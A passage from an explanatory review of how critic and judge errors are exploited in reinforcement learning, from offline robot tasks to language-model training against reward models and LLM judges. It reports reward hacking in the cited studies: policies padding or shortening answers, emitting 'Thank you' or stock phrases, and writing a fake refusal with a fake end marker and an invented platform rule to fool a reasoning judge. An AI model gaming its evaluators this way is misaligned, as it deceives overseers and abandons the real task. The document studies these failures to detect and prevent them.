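|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC without pessimism | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
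| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

CQL and Cal-QL start at about the same level, so CQL's low values seem to do harm mainly after interaction resumes. On the pen-turning task, CQL's score then fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Dropping pessimism when interaction resumed gave worse results on average.

Calibration matters most for narrow datasets. In a maze where all the data came from one route, CQL's estimates were far too low and its policy never recovered from the initial drop. With diverse data from a similar maze, CQL and Cal-QL performed about equally. The task stayed the same in both phases, so the experiments do not show what happens if it changes.

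### When the critic is not the main limit

Better value estimates help only if the policy uses them. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separately varied the amounts of data used to train the critic and the policy, in 15,488 runs across eight environments. They combined three ways of training the critic with three ways of deriving a policy from it. How the policy was derived often affected performance more than how the critic was trained.

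One study compared weighted imitation, which IQL normally uses, with following the critic's gradient under an imitation constraint, as TD3+BC does. The gradient method performed about as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walker with varied but poor data, policies trained from the same IQL critic scored 99 with weighted imitation and 191 with the gradient method. Weighted imitation can only mix recorded actions, and a few records with very large weights can dominate its training. One maze task was an exception because the choice of critic mattered more there.

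The policy's behaviour in unfamiliar states was another limit. The team took IQL agents trained offline on six tasks, continued training them online, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many environments, online training improved the actions only in states the agent itself visited. Accuracy hardly changed in states from the dataset, including those held out from training.

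Pessimism about actions does not directly address the problem that the agent may have to act in states missing from the data. Broader data helped more than near-optimal data, even when it came from an expert with added noise. Moving each action slightly up the critic's gradient during testing also improved many policies. This kind of search can exploit critic errors, so the critics must have been fairly reliable near the policy's own actions.

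That result depends on how the critics were trained. The study included only methods in which the policy does not affect the critic's training, so it left out the feedback loop that causes estimates to explode. It also tuned the strength of the imitation constraint for each setting. The evidence suggests that more pessimism helps little once a method has contained the critic's errors, but it does not show that a method needs no protection against them.

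### Long chains of estimates

Errors in the critic can still limit performance when the data covers the task well. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, the study with the combination lock, Park and colleagues also tested offline methods on four hard simulated robot tasks with up to a billion transitions each. They removed test goals that might require unfamiliar behaviour, and used easier versions of the tasks to check that the data was good enough to learn from.

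IQL, SAC with an imitation term, a contrastive method and plain imitation all fell well short of solving the full set of tasks. None succeeded at all on the hardest task, moving eight cubes. Enlarging the SAC-based method's network to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not solve them. Changing the number of critics, the regularisation or the learning rate did not fix the problem either.

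One explanation is that errors add up over long chains of bootstrapping. Penalising unfamiliar actions does not shorten these chains, but using longer targets does. A task of 4,096 steps needs 4,096 links if each target spans one step, but only 64 if each spans 64 steps. With an error of 0.01 per link and no discounting, the total errors are about 41 and 0.64.

Using several real rewards in each target substantially improved the SAC-based method on many of the tasks. Splitting the policy into two levels, one that picks subgoals and one that reaches them, helped on others. SHARSA, the paper's own method, does both. It samples subgoals from an imitation policy, picks the one with the highest estimated value and uses imitation to reach it. This limits the choice to subgoals that resemble the data. SHARSA and its variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither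 solved all of them completely.

Multi-step targets also have a drawback, because they count the rewards of the recorded actions. If an agent reached a good state and then acted badly for 64 steps, the target undervalues that state. Park and colleagues note that these methods assume the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

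## Which uses of a critic in language-model training can a policy exploit?

The robot methods in earlier sections, such as DDPG and TD3, adjust the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, even towards untried actions. Language-model training usually samples whole answers and then makes each sampled token more or less likely. The critic affects only the credit each token receives, so how much harm its errors can do depends on how training calculates that credit.

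In the standard formulation, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is commonly 1. A critic or a learned judge can enter this process in four ways:

| Use | What the network supplies | Can its errors change which behaviour training favours? |
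|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An expected return to subtract from the observed one | Not on average |
| Bootstrapped advantage | Estimates of later states, in place of part of the observed return | Yes |
| Step score | An extra reward for each step | Yes, and so can an exact score |
| Terminal value | An estimate for the state where an unfinished task stops | Yes |

GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline instead of a learned critic. Engineers can still add scores for individual steps to the reward, and a policy can exploit those scores.

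### Why a wrong baseline is harmless on average

The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average return from that state. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common method with a critic, raises the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage, lowers the probability of the others, and limits the size of each change.

The simplest estimate of the advantage is the observed return minus a baseline b, where b is the critic's estimate for the current state. The baseline's contribution to the average update is

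Σ π(a|s) × b × ∇log π(a|s) = b × ∇Σ π(a|s) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and lead to returns of 1 and 0. The correct baseline of 0.5 gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. A critic that estimates 5 instead gives −4 and −5, so training lowers the probability of whichever token it samples. It lowers the worse token more, and on average the better one gains at the same rate as before. The updates are much noisier, but the policy has nothing to exploit. This only works if b does not depend on the action.

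### How critic error enters the advantage

Observed returns are noisy, so PPO usually replaces part of them with the critic's estimates. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, defined the usual formula. With the TD error δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the estimated advantage is

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one reward and the critic's value for the next state. At λ = 1, the critic's values for all later states cancel, so the estimate is the observed return minus V(sₜ).

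To see what happens in between, let e(s) be the critic's error in state s. The state l steps ahead appears in two neighbouring TD errors. Its error has a weight of γ(γλ)^(l−1) in the first and −(γλ)^l in the second, which add up to γ(1 − λ)(γλ)^(l−1). The total error in the advantage is therefore

−e(sₜ) + Σ γ(1 − λ)(γλ)^(l−1) e(sₜ₊ₗ), with the sum running over l = 1, 2, 3, …

The first term is a baseline that is the same for every action. The other terms depend on where the action leads. At λ = 1 on complete episodes, their weights are zero, so the critic's accuracy does not affect the average update. When λ is below 1, an action can gain credit by leading to states that the critic overrates. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias worse than noise because more samples do not remove it.

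Suppose γ = 1 and a token that starts a confident phrase makes the critic overrate each of the next 20 states by 0.3. With λ = 0.95, this error adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 0.19, to the token's advantage. With λ = 0.99 it adds about 0.05, and with λ = 1 it adds nothing.

An error that is equal in all unfinished states can still affect whether the policy continues or stops, because there is no error once the answer has ended. If the critic overrates every unfinished answer by 0.3, continuing gains up to 0.3 over stopping, and the reverse is true if it underrates them all by 0.3.

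### Value models for long reasoning

One such case occurred in mathematical reasoning. Engineers often start the critic, or value model, as a copy of a reward model trained to score finished responses. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that such a critic gives lower values to earlier tokens, where the response looks less complete. Their plot of estimated advantages by token position showed the largest positive bias at the earliest tokens. The policy's responses became much shorter and less accurate, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

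The formula above may explain why this happens. If the critic underrates incomplete answers, its estimate rises with any token that brings the end closer. The policy then gets credit for finishing sooner, even when longer reasoning would have earned more reward.

Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) first trains the critic on the final rewards of answers from a fixed policy. During training, it uses a λ below 1 for the policy and λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so the critic doesn't learn from its own estimates. After this pretraining, the length collapse disappeared. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%.

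The team also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Policy's λ | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

The only setting without bias from later states did worst. Once the critic was reasonably accurate, the benefit of less noise outweighed the harm from the added bias.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's update at any λ, which conflicts with the result of Schulman and colleagues. In their derivation, Yuan and colleagues correctly drop the estimate for the current state, but the remaining returns still contain the critic's estimates of later states, which depend on the action.

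*VAPO* (2025), a successor from the same company, ByteDance, shows how much the value model matters. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. The score was 11 without value pretraining and 33 without separate λ settings for critic and policy, while plain PPO scored 5.

With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. VAPO therefore raises the policy's λ with the length of the answer:

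λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. In both cases the final reward's weight at the first token is about two billionths, so the critic still supplies almost all the credit for early tokens. VAPO's high score suggests that its critic was good enough to guide the policy there, but this evidence is indirect, because a policy can improve overall while following some of its critic's errors.

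### Critics for whole turns

An agent that searches the web or uses other tools works in turns, writing a complete query or command and receiving a result before writing the next. Credit that fades with every token barely reaches the previous turn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) therefore treats everything the agent writes in a turn as a single action and estimates values per turn. *VETTA* (2026) trains one small critic with two outputs, a value for the whole turn and a value for each token within it.

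Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add up the TD errors within each turn. With γ = 1, all the estimates inside the turn cancel, leaving

δ(turn) = reward + V(start of next turn) − V(start of this turn)

Only errors at the boundaries between turns affect this sum. The method, MPO, applies generalised advantage estimation to these sums with λ = 0.8 per turn, then shifts credit between the tokens of a turn while keeping the turn's average credit fixed. An error inside a turn can therefore favour one token over another but cannot raise that average.

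Across 2,048 runs of a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates within a run. This supports assigning credit by turn, but it does not show that the estimates were right.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt. BrowseComp-Plus tests web search and GAIA tests general assistance. SAO is another method that uses a critic.

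| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 | 33.9 |
| PPO | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| VAPO | 43.2 | 33.9 |
| SAO | 43.8 | 35.6 |
| MPO, equal credit within each turn | 41.8 | 34.2 |
| MPO | 48.1 | 39.5 |

Turn-level credit alone beat PPO only slightly, and most of the gain came from also distinguishing between tokens. Critic-based methods had a clearer advantage on Automation Bench, where GRPO scored 4.3%, PPO 11.7% and MPO 13.3%. The team trained each variant only once when testing MPO's components, and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

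Late in training, MPO's critic also had a higher explained variance than PPO's. This is the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts:

1 − Var(return − estimate)/Var(return)

A critic that overestimated every return by the same amount would get a perfect score of 1, even though this error can favour continuing over stopping. Ren and colleagues add that each policy generates its own test data, so the comparison does not measure the critic's accuracy alone.

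Token-level critics can fail badly in this setting. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) examines a PPO run that failed on multi-turn search. It attributes the instability to accumulated critic errors and noise, with the final reward doing little to constrain the critic's value estimates for intermediate states. This diagnosis fits the theory of bootstrapping but does not establish that the policy exploited the critic, because an unstable critic can ruin training even if the policy does not learn to reach states that the critic overrates.

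### Step scores that add up

A process reward model scores each step of an answer. If training adds these scores to the reward, any mistakes in them are reward errors, and the policy maximises the sum of the scores, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

Summing step scores can reward unnecessary steps even if every score is exact. Suppose a judge scores each step with the true probability of eventual success, which is currently 0.9. One more step before the final answer earns 0.9. Ten steps that change nothing earn 9, so the policy learns to delay its answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey, notes that summing also amplifies the judge's errors.

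*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how summing step scores assigns credit in a real answer whose solution is wrong. The answer's first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. Under summation, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores, with γ = 1. The last column shows the credit under PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning), the method the paper proposes.

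| Step | Judge's score | Summed credit | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

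The judge correctly gives negative scores to the wrong steps, but summing the scores strongly encourages the planning steps and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. In training, the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

PURE values an answer by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its credit, and later steps get zero. To do this without changing the rest of the training code, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights summing to 1. As T approaches 0, all the weight falls on the lowest score. The table uses T = 1, which spreads the weight widely, but every step of the failed answer still gets negative credit, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step. The training runs used T = 0.1, which would bring the first step's credit to −0.66, close to the minimum of −0.70.

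### What happened when PURE trained a policy

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that initially averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to around 30%. With PURE and no other reward, the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on verified final answers alone.

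PURE delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every run that relied only on the judge. The policy had learned to write things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The team explains that the judge scores each step of an answer without knowing whether anything follows, so it can give a high score to a harmless but useless opening. Using the minimum step score adds to the problem, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

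A faulty baseline produced another exploit. In one version, the team subtracted the average score of other answers at every step, so the total deduction depended on the number of steps. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total score of 0.5. If one has two steps and the other has ten, they end up with 0.3 and −0.5. The policy learned to put its whole answer into one very long step. PURE avoids this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by a fixed maximum length.

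Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the gain over verified answers alone came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The combination also had the highest average for the two other models tested. In one run with double the weight on the judge's scores, however, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that the verifier accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

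*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE with two other judges, one trained on labelled steps and one trained without labels. The general 7-billion-parameter model began to exploit both judges before training ended. Two models exploited the judge trained on labels so quickly that the team could not evaluate them. A smaller mathematics model scored four points higher on average over three benchmarks when trained with the judge that used no labels than when trained with verified answers. A step judge can therefore be useful for a while before the policy learns to exploit it.

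### Rewarding progress instead of position

Another way to avoid rewarding steps that change nothing is to reward the change in a score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this method, called potential-based reward shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It adds the bonus described earlier, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential of a state. In the example of the judge that correctly gives 0.9, a step that changes nothing gets a bonus of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 when γ = 1.

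Over an episode of N steps, the discounted bonuses are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … + γ^N Φ(s_N) − γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1))

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential does not depend on the policy's actions, so if the potential is also zero wherever an episode ends, the bonuses add the same amount to every policy's return from a given start. The best policies therefore stay the same, even if Φ is a very inaccurate critic.

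Shaping can change which choice is best if the potential of the final state isn't zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped returns are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the first, even though its reward is lower. If both final potentials are set to zero, the agent chooses the second.

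Generalised advantage estimation is closely related to potential-based reward shaping. Schulman and colleagues point out that if the potential Φ is the critic V, the shaped reward is the TD error δ. At λ = 1, the critic's estimates for later states cancel over a complete episode. A lower λ discounts the shaped rewards more steeply than the potentials inside them, so these estimates cancel only partly and their errors remain in the advantage estimate.

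### When the task is unfinished

Now suppose that training stops a rollout after M steps, before the task is finished, and uses the critic as the potential. The shaped return is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(M−1) r_(M−1) + γ^M V(s_M) − V(s₀)

This is the truncated objective with a constant subtracted, so the policy can raise its score by reaching a state the critic overrates. Setting λ = 1 does not prevent this, because there is no final return to replace V(s_M).

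Grześ notes that the last state of a rollout counts as terminal, and recommends setting its potential to zero. This removes the critic's influence, but also all information about later rewards. If the task's only reward comes at the end, every unfinished rollout from the same start then gets the same return, and the policy learns nothing from them.

An agent might have a 200-turn programming task with a single reward at the end. Training cuts rollouts off after 20 turns and uses the critic's estimate in place of the later reward, with γ = 1. One policy writes code with a 60% chance of eventual success, and the critic correctly values the result at 0.6. Another writes a confident progress report and has a 30% chance of success, but the critic values that state at 0.7, so training favours the second policy. Rewards from rollouts that continue to the end can correct the critic, but if there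 are none, the mistake can persist, as at the edge-of-reach states described earlier. An overseer's approval could replace the critic's estimate, but the policy would then optimise for approval.

There is no direct evidence of this kind of exploitation in language models. Yang and colleagues find that most language-model training uses no critic and relies on full observed returns, and that bootstrapped credit remains largely unexplored. ByteDance's truncated version of PPO uses a critic's estimates for unfinished answers, but it trains the critic on finished answers, so final rewards can correct the critic's errors.

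The length collapse in PPO is the closest example of a policy exploiting a critic in language-model training. Yuan and colleagues measured the critic's bias, saw the policy change in the direction the bias favoured, and stopped the collapse by correcting the critic. But the critic was biased from the start, so the experiment does not show a policy finding new errors in an initially accurate critic.

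A direct test would continue many rollouts from the states where training normally stops and compare their average return with the critic's estimate. VinePPO, which Pan and colleagues cover, already estimates values from extra rollouts instead of a value network. No published experiment seems to track the critic's error while a language-model agent trains on unfinished tasks with a learned terminal value.

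## What happens when a language model is trained against a learned judge?

A learned judge is a network whose score serves as the reward. It may be a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, or a language model given written grading instructions. Like a critic, it overrates some outputs, and training the language model to score higher makes those outputs more common. These errors are in the reward, not in the critic.

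A judge usually scores finished answers, apart from the step-level scores described earlier. It doesn't learn from its own estimates, so its errors don't accumulate through bootstrapping. However, engineers often freeze the judge during training, so new experience can't correct it as it can a critic. An answer that a frozen judge overrates gets the same high score every time. To detect this overrating, researchers need a gold evaluator, a more trusted measure of success that they keep out of training.

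Most language-model training reinforces only answers the policy has already sampled, so a flaw in the judge has no effect until the policy samples an answer that triggers it.

### Why the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can safely optimise a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this model to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised language models against the smaller reward models, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score, called the gold score, rose at first and later fell.

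Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, it falls to 1.16. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

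Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training them on more comparisons also raised the gold score. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because it did not raise the gold score available at a given KL divergence from the original policy.

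Independent Gaussian noise cannot explain the decline in the gold score, because with such noise a fixed share of any increase in the reward model's score is real, as in the earlier formula a/(a + b). Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. An offline critic fails in a similar way on out-of-distribution actions.

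*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model. It adds that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but produced no explicit law for its effect. Gao and colleagues themselves warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could actively manipulate a reward model. They thought the models of the time were too weak to do this.

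### When the gold evaluator shares the error

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, score well as judges on standard tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they also provide better rewards for training. The gold evaluator, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, either directly or after reasoning, then used these models as judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

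Training against judges that gave a score directly reproduced the pattern from 2022. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and allowed the gold score to peak higher, but the decline occurred with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A KL penalty did not prevent it either.

With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had stopped doing the tasks. For example, when a prompt requested 350 words on habits that lead to success, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters generated a refusal, which cited a platform rule against the request. The output continued with a fake end-of-response marker, praise for the refusal as correct, and a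 made-up rule banning exactly this kind of essay. All of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

Rewriting the gold evaluator's instructions to target the trick did not help. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In creative writing, the policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, a higher win rate than much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 achieved. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so this result doesn't show how judges from other developers would score the outputs.

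The judges' agreement with the gold evaluator did not predict these outcomes. The table gives agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, direct score with a written rubric | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Never becomes high |
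| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold evaluator | 85.9 | Keeps rising, through adversarial outputs |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold evaluator | 89.3 | Keeps rising, through adversarial outputs |

A likely explanation is that judges trained on the gold evaluator's reasoning also learned its blind spots, so a policy that exploited the judge also exploited the gold evaluator. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, but the pattern appeared only with judges trained on that reasoning.

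Researchers often detect exploitation by looking for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a better judge's. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, uses a stronger judge from another model family, but cautions that its scores are not ground truth. In the experiment with reasoning judges, both scores ended up high, so a researcher looking only at the gap would have concluded that training had succeeded.

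### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Mathematics problems allow a firmer check because an answer can be compared with the known solution. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used this check on models that judge their own work. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school problems and then judged its answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

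On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Accuracy was this low because Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning. The gap between the two figures follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected)

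The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy, and a policy that already gets most answers right makes few errors for the judge to accept. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and the measured gap was 0.74. When the model could reason, on a related set of problems, its initial accuracy was 0.84 and the gap after training was only 0.09.

Zhou then showed the same answers to judges that had not been used in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

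| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row comes from the first of three training runs, which averaged 65% after training. Requiring three model families to agree still let most of the errors through, partly because each judge was lenient. Even if their mistakes had been independent, the individual rates in the table imply that 47% of the wrong answers would have passed all three. Stronger evidence of a shared weakness is that after the policy was trained against one judge, all the others accepted a larger share of its wrong answers.

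Using the three-family panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Similarly, taking the minimum of several critics' estimates does not correct an error they all share.

A control run rewarded answers that matched the known solution but was otherwise identical to the main runs. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy barely changed, so its growth in the main runs came from using the judge as the reward. Results varied more when a Gemma model served as both policy and judge, with clear inflation in three of five runs and none in the other two.

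Selection without any training had a similar effect. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the one it rated highest. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap between the model's approval and the true success rate from 0.20 to 0.59, but raised the success rate only from 27% to 29%.

The Qwen judge could solve 93% of the mathematics problems itself, and it accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers when it had to write its own solution first. Its mistakes in judging seem to have come more from seeing a finished answer than from a lack of mathematical ability.

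### Which flaw a policy finds first

Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics at all, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". A judge may have many such flaws, and a policy usually exploits only one or two of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one it will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × propensity × false-positive rate

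The propensity is how often the untrained policy produces the pattern, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that training initially rewards the pattern. The following figures come from a run with 256 responses per step:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 |
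| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 |

The judge accepted the second pattern more often, but the policy wrote the first almost four times as often. The policy exploited the bracket first, starting at step 40, as predicted from exposure.

The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges and 14 known patterns. In 12 of the runs, the policy came to exploit a pattern, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone predicted the first pattern in six runs, and propensity alone did so in two. Exposure also predicted when exploitation started, which on the fitted curve was about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4.

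Exposure describes only the start of training. In the run with the bracket, "Thought process:" began to spread rapidly ten steps after the bracket did and eventually replaced it. Even when most responses use one exploit, another can gain if the policy still samples it and the judge accepts it more often.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Because GRPO compares responses within a group, a reward is worth more when few of them earn one. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, an accepted response gets an advantage of

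√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

On hard problems, q was about 0.2 and the advantage about 1.9, compared with about 0.64 and 0.7 on easy ones. An exploit also has to score above the average response. Suppose the judge accepts some pattern 60% of the time. On hard problems, this is far above average, and the pattern's mean advantage is about 0.94. On easy problems, it is slightly below average, and the mean advantage is −0.08, so training makes the pattern rarer. Like Zhou's limit on the gap, this means the risk is on tasks that the policy mostly fails.

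The experiments by Lyu and colleagues are causal but artificial. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and produced the patterns by itself just 19 times in 174,760 responses. The team therefore planted them in earlier training data, replacing about a quarter of the examples in the main runs with ones that contained the patterns. Exposure also identified the first exploited pattern in all six further runs, which had only two planted patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the data. A larger policy might find flaws that nobody has listed, and exposure cannot rank those.

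A judge's general accuracy predicts these flaws poorly. One judge was right on 98% of ordinary answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was right on 93%, and policies exploited it in only one of three runs. A much larger judge, released in 2026 with 35 billion parameters, accepted the bracket on 85% of problems but almost none of the other patterns.

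*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, across 12 combinations of policy and judge, exploitation was less severe when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69). How far the judge's ability exceeded the policy's did not determine how soon exploitation began, although 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

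In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) put known biases into judges instead of planting patterns in the policy. Their method separates how easily a policy discovers a bias from how much the policy can gain by exploiting it.

### Which of a judge's errors spread to new questions

A judge can also do harm by rejecting good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could either answer a factual question or say "I don't know". They received a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for declining.

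When a grader's errors are specific to individual answers, learning to exploit them on training questions helps a model very little on new ones. In one test, the grader accepted a random 35% of all possible wrong answers. By the end of training, it accepted about 84% of the wrong answers the model gave to training questions, so the model had learned which wrong answers would be accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of the model's wrong answers, no better than chance.

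The judge's errors did spread to other questions when they affected a whole kind of question. Among the 750 training questions, the Llama model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known, but still named those of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten the answers.

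To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Refusals by Llama | Refusals by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The percentages are for former-state capitals that the model knew but had not seen in training. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, rejecting all 12 raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. The loss also did not show in the models' overall accuracy or refusal rate.

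Here the policy stopped giving the answers, so it could no longer earn a reward for them. Similarly, a critic's underestimates persist because the agent rarely tries actions that the critic underrates.

A policy also carries the form of its answers over to new questions, because it can use the same form for any question. When a grader favoured long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This helps explain why stock phrases are such effective exploits, while a wrong answer that a judge happens to accept for one question is of little use for others. The experiments covered only short factual questions, and a penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour, so longer tasks may give different results.

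### Rubrics and the strength of the check

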